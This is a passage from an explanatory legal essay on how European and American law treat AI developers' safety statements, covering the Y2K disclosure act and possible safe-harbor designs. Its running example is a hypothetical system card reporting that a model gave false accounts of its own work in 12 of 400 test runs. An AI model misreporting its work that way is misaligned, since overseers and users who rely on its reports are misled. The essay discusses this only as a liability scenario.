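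These rights depend heavily on where the employee works. The directive operates through national laws. Every member country had adopted one by July 2025, but the Commission had not yet confirmed that they all met the directive's standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the act. Most staff of the leading developers work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco who tells the AI Office about a breach of only the AI Act may fall outside both the European and American systems, since California's general whistleblower law covers breaches of American law. Google DeepMind's staff in London rely on a British statute.

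### Consumers and investors

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers what a business says in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A statement is misleading if it is false or presented in a way likely to deceive the average consumer, and if it is also likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. Authorities do not have to prove fault, and courts can require the business to produce evidence for its factual claims. The directive may not cover a technical report written for researchers, but it would cover a figure from that report on a sales page. A developer may also mislead consumers if it advertises that it has signed the Code of Practice and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it.

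European securities law gives companies less freedom to stay silent than American law does. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, a company whose shares trade on an EU market at its own request must publish inside information as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, unpublished information about the company that would probably have a significant effect on its share price. If a developer listed in Paris learned from tests that it had to withdraw its main model, it would have to say so promptly, whereas a developer listed only in the United States could often wait for its next regular report. The Paris company could delay if immediate publication would harm its legitimate interests, for example while it repaired a security flaw, as long as the delay did not contradict its earlier announcements and the information stayed secret.

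### The five sentences in Europe

The risk judgment "We judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low" is probably safer in Europe than in the United States. A developer in Europe does not first have to persuade a judge that the sentence is noncommercial, and *Hertel* weighs in favour of a cautious opinion on a matter of public concern. The AI Office can still question the assessment behind the sentence and fine the developer for negligence.

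A developer that uses the measurement of 12 false accounts in 400 test runs to sell its model faces similar risks in Europe and the United States. European consumer law, like California's, can punish an honest error. The main difference arises when a developer listed in the EU finds that the true figure was 40. If the correction would move its share price, the developer must publish it without being asked.

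California enforces the promise about safeguards more directly than Europe does, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. In Europe the framework is part of a voluntary code, so the AI Office would have to show that the developer had breached the AI Act itself, for instance by failing to reduce a systemic risk. The office can accept a developer's commitments during an investigation and make them legally binding. The maximum fine for a large company is also far higher under the AI Act than SB 53's $1 million.

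European authorities have more freedom than American ones to restrict a sales claim such as "our most reliable model yet". An American state's ban on a true and fair sales claim has to pass the *Central Hudson* test, whereas after *markt intern* a European country needs only reasonable grounds and a proportionate measure.

"Governments should require outside testing" is political speech, which the Strasbourg court gives countries the least latitude to restrict. A law punishing the developer for saying it would almost certainly fail in Europe as well.

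## Should safety publications have a legal tier of their own?

American judges, unlike those of the European Court of Human Rights, usually start by deciding which category the speech belongs to, so developers who want more protection for safety publications in the United States may need a new category. The Supreme Court could create one by holding that the First Amendment protects statements about AI safety more strongly than commercial speech, and Congress and the states would have to comply. Alternatively, a legislature could pass a statute that makes it harder to sue over such statements. The legislature could limit the statute to particular claims, give it an expiry date, or repeal it if it worked badly.

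### Why courts are unlikely to create a tier

In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that courts should decide whether a category of speech deserves protection by weighing its value against its costs to society. A 1999 federal law made it a crime to sell depictions of animal cruelty, and a jury had convicted Robert Stevens under it for selling videos of dogfights. The Court called the government's test "startling and dangerous" and struck down the law, eight to one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the few unprotected categories, such as fraud, defamation and incitement, rest on long tradition, and that judges have no general power to add others.

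Five years later, in *Reed*, an Arizona case about town signs, the Court held that a law that singles out a subject is content-based even if legislators had harmless motives and took no side. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but worried about the rule, because ordinary regulations on securities and prescription-drug labels also depend on subject. In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Court then declined to treat speech by professionals such as doctors and lawyers as a separate category with less protection. In its brief on Oregon's drug-price law, xAI quoted that decision's warning against marking off new categories and called commercial speech a "notable exception" to it.

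*Stevens* and *NIFLA* concerned attempts to reduce protection, whereas a safety tier would mostly raise it above the level for commercial speech. Neither case forbids that, and the Court raised protection in *New York Times v. Sullivan* by requiring proof of actual malice. But to create a safety tier, judges would have to decide that statements about AI deserve more room for error than statements about cars or medicines, which is very close to the weighing of social value that the Court rejected in *Stevens*. Judges also have little need for a new tier, since they can classify an assessment of risk as noncommercial and protect it fully if they think it deserves more protection than an advertisement.

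American law already varies protection partly by subject. Judges decide whether speech is commercial partly by looking at whether the speaker is talking about its own products. They also consider whether speech involves a matter of public concern. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont construction company had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court let the builder keep $350,000 in damages without proving actual malice because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. A developer's lawyers could cite these precedents, but they would need a suitable case. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the Court makes First Amendment rules in whatever disputes reach it, often in charged political settings, and that those rules are then applied in unrelated fields.

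### The Year 2000 Act

U.S. Congress created a legal tier of this kind for statements about the Year 2000 computer bug in the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which President Bill Clinton signed that October. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies that had tested their systems had information that others needed, but the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that they hesitated to share it because they feared lawsuits if their disclosures proved inaccurate.

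The act covered almost any statement about how a system would handle the date change, including test results, plans and estimates. Anyone who sued over a false statement had to prove that it was material and that the company knew it was false, intended to deceive, or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. The plaintiff had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, whereas most civil plaintiffs need only show that their claim is more likely true than not. Defamation plaintiffs faced a similar standard, roughly the one public officials have faced since *Sullivan*.

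A company could get further protection by clearly labelling a written statement a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". An opponent in a lawsuit could not then use the document against the company to prove that its contents were true. If a bank had disclosed in this way that 3% of its machines had failed a test, a customer suing over a lost payment would have had to prove the failures some other way. A judge could lift the restriction if the company had used the label in bad faith.

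Until July 2001, the act also let competitors exchange information about fixing the bug without breaching antitrust law, as long as they did not agree to fix prices, divide markets or boycott anyone. Federal agencies could run voluntary surveys, but they had to keep the answers confidential, and nobody could use the answers in a civil suit.

Congress left a lot out. The act did not protect a company against:

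- regulators and other public bodies enforcing the law
- securities claims over documents filed with the SEC or statements made while selling shares
- consumers suing over what an advertisement or sales offer had told them
- claims for breach of an existing contract or warranty, in most cases
- requests for an injunction, or claims that did not depend entirely on the protected statement

Sellers of repair services had to warn customers that the act might reduce their rights to sue over what the seller told them. The act protected only statements made by 14 July 2001.

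### Did companies say more?

In February 1999, four months after the act passed, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that companies were still reluctant to report poor progress, most often citing fear of litigation and of losing a competitive advantage. The act could not remove the fear of losing customers. Companies may also have held back partly because the act did not apply to government lawsuits, which somewhat dampened its effect, according to EDUCAUSE's *Congress passes Year 2000 Legislation*.

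The best evidence that the act helped comes from the confidential surveys. John Koskinen, who led the federal government's preparations, told the House of Representatives that November that confidentiality "substantially increases the likelihood of candid responses". He said some companies had admitted they were behind their industry's goals (International Information Programs' *Text* (1999), a State Department copy of his testimony). Koskinen was hardly neutral, because the administration had asked for the act. The surveys also left gaps. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, said the government lacked information on railways, health care and local police, and suggested that compulsory disclosure might be necessary, but later surveys filled some of the gaps without it.

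The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), credited the smooth transition partly to information sharing and said that the 1998 act had relieved some antitrust concerns. Nobody can say how much the act contributed on its own, because companies had other reasons to share information. The SEC reminded listed companies that its anti-fraud rules covered their readiness for the date change, and took action against brokers who had failed to report on theirs. Congress passed a second law in 1999 to discourage frivolous lawsuits. Every company also faced the same fixed deadline.

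The record after the deadline is more discouraging. Hundreds of failures came to light, none of them serious, but the committee thought that nobody would ever know the full number because companies had no incentive to report them. The act still protected such statements for more than a year, which lowered the legal risk, but companies had nothing to gain from reporting once the danger had passed.

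### The case for protection

A developer that publishes safety findings takes on legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to others. When OpenAI published the results of a more realistic test, Adam Raine's parents could quote them in their lawsuit. A rival that never ran or published such a test gave plaintiffs no such results to quote, and could still learn from OpenAI's method. Researchers, regulators and customers also use the information without taking on that risk.

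Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed risk report is worth $2 million to a developer, mostly because it increases customers' trust in the developer. A lawsuit over the report would cost the developer $100 million and has a 5% chance of happening, so its expected cost is $5 million. The developer expects to lose $3 million by publishing, so it stays silent. If legal protection cuts the chance of a suit to 1%, the expected cost falls to $1 million, and the developer expects to gain $1 million by publishing. With these figures, it will publish whenever the chance of a suit is below 2%. The report might be worth $50 million to everyone else, but the developer does not count that benefit when deciding.

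The argument is weaker if the developer could face the same suit without publishing. If there is already a 4% chance that employees, victims or outside researchers will reveal the facts and someone will sue, publishing adds only one percentage point to the risk, an expected cost of $1 million, and the developer should publish even without protection. This may be true of many incidents, including July's attack on Hugging Face. Protection is likely to matter more for the results of private tests, which outsiders would otherwise never see.

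A legislature could instead require developers to publish, as SB 53 does for some information. This is simpler and also covers developers that would rather not publish. But after the Ninth Circuit's ruling on climate reports, California may be unable to compel developers to publish their judgments about catastrophic risk. Legal protection for publishing those judgments voluntarily could then be one of the few ways left to encourage it.

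### The case against

The most serious worry is that a separate tier would protect false reassurances. Suppose a false report is worth $10 million to a developer because it wins contracts. At a 5% risk of a $100 million suit, the developer expects to gain $5 million by lying. If the tier cut that risk to 1%, the expected gain would rise to $9 million. Protecting only honest mistakes should keep the liar's risk at 5%, but only if plaintiffs can tell a lie from a mistake. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that wants strict liability for frontier AI, argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because the evidence is inside the developers' labs.

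Supporters of a tier can answer that plaintiffs may demand documents once a lawsuit is under way, and that employees can report a false figure. But a plaintiff still needs some evidence to reach that stage. A legislature could help by requiring developers to keep their test records in return for protection, and by letting plaintiffs prove on the ordinary civil standard that a developer knew a statement was false. The 1998 act required clear and convincing evidence even of deliberate deception, which made lies harder to punish than necessary.

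Another objection is that companies would present marketing as research. The 1998 act dealt with this fairly well by excluding advertisements and offers to consumers, but its rule would be hard to apply to a system card, which a developer may send both to scientists and to a hospital's purchasing department. Congress could protect the card when it appears on the developer's website but not when a salesperson uses it to win a contract. It could also require a warning like the one the act required from sellers of repair services.

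A tier for developers might also favour companies over their critics, who have less money for lawyers and often depend on the company for access. Developers' terms of service can expose outside researchers to account suspensions or legal threats, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), and the Federation of American Scientists has asked Congress for a safe harbor for research on generative AI platforms. The tier could also be seen as levelling the field, because critics already have more constitutional protection for factual errors than the company does, as Justice Chin complained in the Nike case. The simplest way to avoid favouring companies is to protect anyone who publishes about a model's safety. The 1998 act covered people who reviewed or commented on a statement as well as the company that issued it.

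Injured people could also lose remedies. In the invented figures, protection saves the developer $4 million on average, and part of that is compensation that plaintiffs would have received. How much they lose depends on whether a law limits suits over statements or suits over harm. Under the 1998 act, someone injured when a machine failed could still sue over the failure. Some recent AI bills would offer immunity for the harm itself in return for publication.

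The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill went back to the state Senate's Assignments Committee in May. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a federal bill in 2025 that would protect developers from liability for errors when professionals such as doctors use AI in their work. It requires developers to publish a model card and keep it up to date. Lummis's office denied that the bill gives "blanket immunity", because it requires disclosure and, as The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* reports, does not cover reckless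 developers.

Such bills secure disclosure but have a serious drawback, because a patient harmed by a careless design loses a claim that has nothing to do with what the developer published. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, takes the opposite approach in its comments on a proposed federal framework. It treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the framework's other rules.

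### Would a special rule survive in court?

A statute that protects speech on only one subject could breach the First Amendment. In 1991 Congress banned most automated calls to mobile phones, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls sued. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress had unlawfully favoured debt collection over political speech. It removed the exemption and kept the ban, so the consultants still could not make their calls.

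A carmaker that was sued over a careless error in its crash-test figures could similarly object that AI developers get a gentler rule. If the carmaker won, the court might strike down the protection rather than extend it to carmakers, which could expose developers to liability for documents they had already published in reliance on it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh tried to limit this problem in *Barr* by indicating that debt collectors should not be liable for calls they made while the exemption was in force.

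Defenders of a tier can reasonably cite *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), in which the Court said that a government may distinguish between subjects within a category of speech it can already punish, if there is no realistic possibility that it is suppressing ideas. A state can punish misleading commercial speech, so it may be lenient about some of it to get more safety information. This argument is weaker for noncommercial speech, and it would fail if the law protected alarming statements but not reassuring ones. The 1998 act also distinguished speech by subject, and it expired without a Supreme Court ruling.

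### Four designs

The existing laws and proposals suggest four ways to write a tier. They protect quite different things.

**A good-faith defence** protects a statement that was honest and reasonable when the developer made it. SB 53 has such a defence, but only for its own ban on misleading statements. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends liability protection for good-faith incident reports in India's telecoms industry. In the United States, NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, raised the possibility in *Liability Rules and Standards* of a safe harbor for companies that share safety information with each other. It also recorded doubts about giving developers a safe harbor for harm caused by their systems.

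**A knowledge standard** would follow the main rule of the 1998 act and make a developer liable only for false statements it made knowingly or recklessly. It would protect careless developers more than a good-faith defence would, because carelessness does not usually amount to recklessness.

**A limit on evidence** prevents a plaintiff from using the document to prove that its contents are true. The 1998 act did this for labelled disclosures. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis that the EU separate AI incident reporting from liability, as aviation does, and create independent bodies to investigate. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for the AI Act, pointing to a 2014 EU aviation regulation that combines compulsory reporting with anonymity and leniency for the people who report.

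**A rule based on procedure** protects a developer that takes certain steps, such as letting an outside reviewer see the evidence before publication and correcting errors promptly. Such a rule need not depend on a publication's subject, so it should be safer from a challenge like the one in *Barr*. AI proposals of this kind have mostly concerned liability for harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, but not from consumer-protection or civil-rights law. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted voluntary panels that test AI models and give participating companies some legal protection. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that a California bill to create these panels had stalled and that Fathom planned a revised version.

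Brundage and colleagues recommend conditional protection for outside auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. They are much warier of protecting developers. They argue that giving developers broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would make things worse for almost everyone.

The table applies each design to the invented system card, on the assumption that a faulty test configuration hid the true count of false accounts, 40 in 400.

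| Sentence | Good-faith defence | Knowledge standard | Limit on evidence | Rule based on procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In 12 of 400 test runs the model gave a false account of its work." | Protects the developer if its checks were reasonable. | Protects the developer unless it knew of the fault or was reckless. | Does not excuse the error. | Protects the developer if a reviewer checked the test and the developer corrected the figure promptly. |
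| "We judge the risk of catastrophic harm to be low." | Protects the developer if it believed this and had done the necessary work. | Protects the developer unless it doubted the judgment. | Has almost no effect, since plaintiffs will say the judgment was wrong. | Protects the developer if a reviewer saw the evidence and readers can see any disagreement. |
| "We will not release a model above this threshold without these safeguards." | Protects a sincere promise, but does not excuse breaking it. | The same. | Has little effect, since plaintiffs will say the developer broke the promise. | Protects a developer that announces a change before acting on it. |
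| "This is our most reliable model yet." | Should not apply to sales claims. | Should not apply. | Has no effect on a suit that says the claim is false. | Should not apply, even if a reviewer approved the card. |
| "Governments should require outside testing." | Adds almost nothing to constitutional protection. | The same. | May not stop plaintiffs from using it to show that the developer knew of a danger. | Adds almost nothing. |

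The good-faith defence and the knowledge standard differ most over careless errors. A developer that ignored an engineer's warning about the configuration would probably lose a good-faith defence, as it would under SB 53, but it might escape liability under the knowledge standard if nobody had suspected that the count was wrong. A hospital that relied on the figure would then have no remedy for a mistake that a routine check would have caught. The good-faith defence therefore does more to encourage careful testing, but a developer may have to spend a lot in court proving that its checks were reasonable.

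The limit on evidence fits the argument for candour best because it protects a developer that publishes accurate bad news but not one that publishes a false reassurance. A plaintiff could still use the false reassurance to show that the developer's statement was untrue. But if the card's figure of 12 in 400 is correct, a customer harmed by the model's false account of its work could not use the card to prove how often the model misreports its work.

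The wording matters because a plaintiff could still use a document to show what the developer knew, as Public Citizen and its allies do with executives' warnings. A rule like the 1998 act's would probably not stop them, and a broader one would make it harder for injured people to show that a developer had ignored a known danger. If such a rule had covered OpenAI's GPT-5 card, Adam Raine's parents could still have asked for the underlying test records, but only if they knew the test existed.

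Courts are badly placed to check a developer's risk judgment, so a rule based on procedure suits it better. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have sought protection for its August risk report by showing METR the evidence before publication and printing METR's criticism beside its own conclusion. Finding enough reviewers would be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a system of private assessors would have to start from scratch, and suggests that a government body might be faster and more independent with only about five leading developers to assess. Smaller companies could struggle to pay for a review, and a developer could shop around for a lenient reviewer.

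These designs can be combined. A narrow law could limit the use of accurate test results as evidence, give a good-faith defence to risk judgments that an outside reviewer had examined, and leave sales claims and broken promises to existing law. That would protect developers less than the 1998 act did, since a careless error in a test result could still lead to a lawsuit, but it would also give them less reason to publish figures they had not checked.

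Only Congress could change the rules for federal and state claims together, as it did in 1998. The bills now before it focus on what developers must publish. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft that would require safety plans, reports on new models and incident reports. The summary in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) mentions protection for whistleblowers but not for the developer's own statements.

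The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would impose similar duties and replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a related provision on state AI laws would leave general consumer-protection laws in place. If Congress adopted both the bill and the provision without a defence for honest mistakes, SB 53's good-faith exception would disappear along with the ban it applies to, but California could still sue under its Unfair Competition Law over an honest error in a sales claim.
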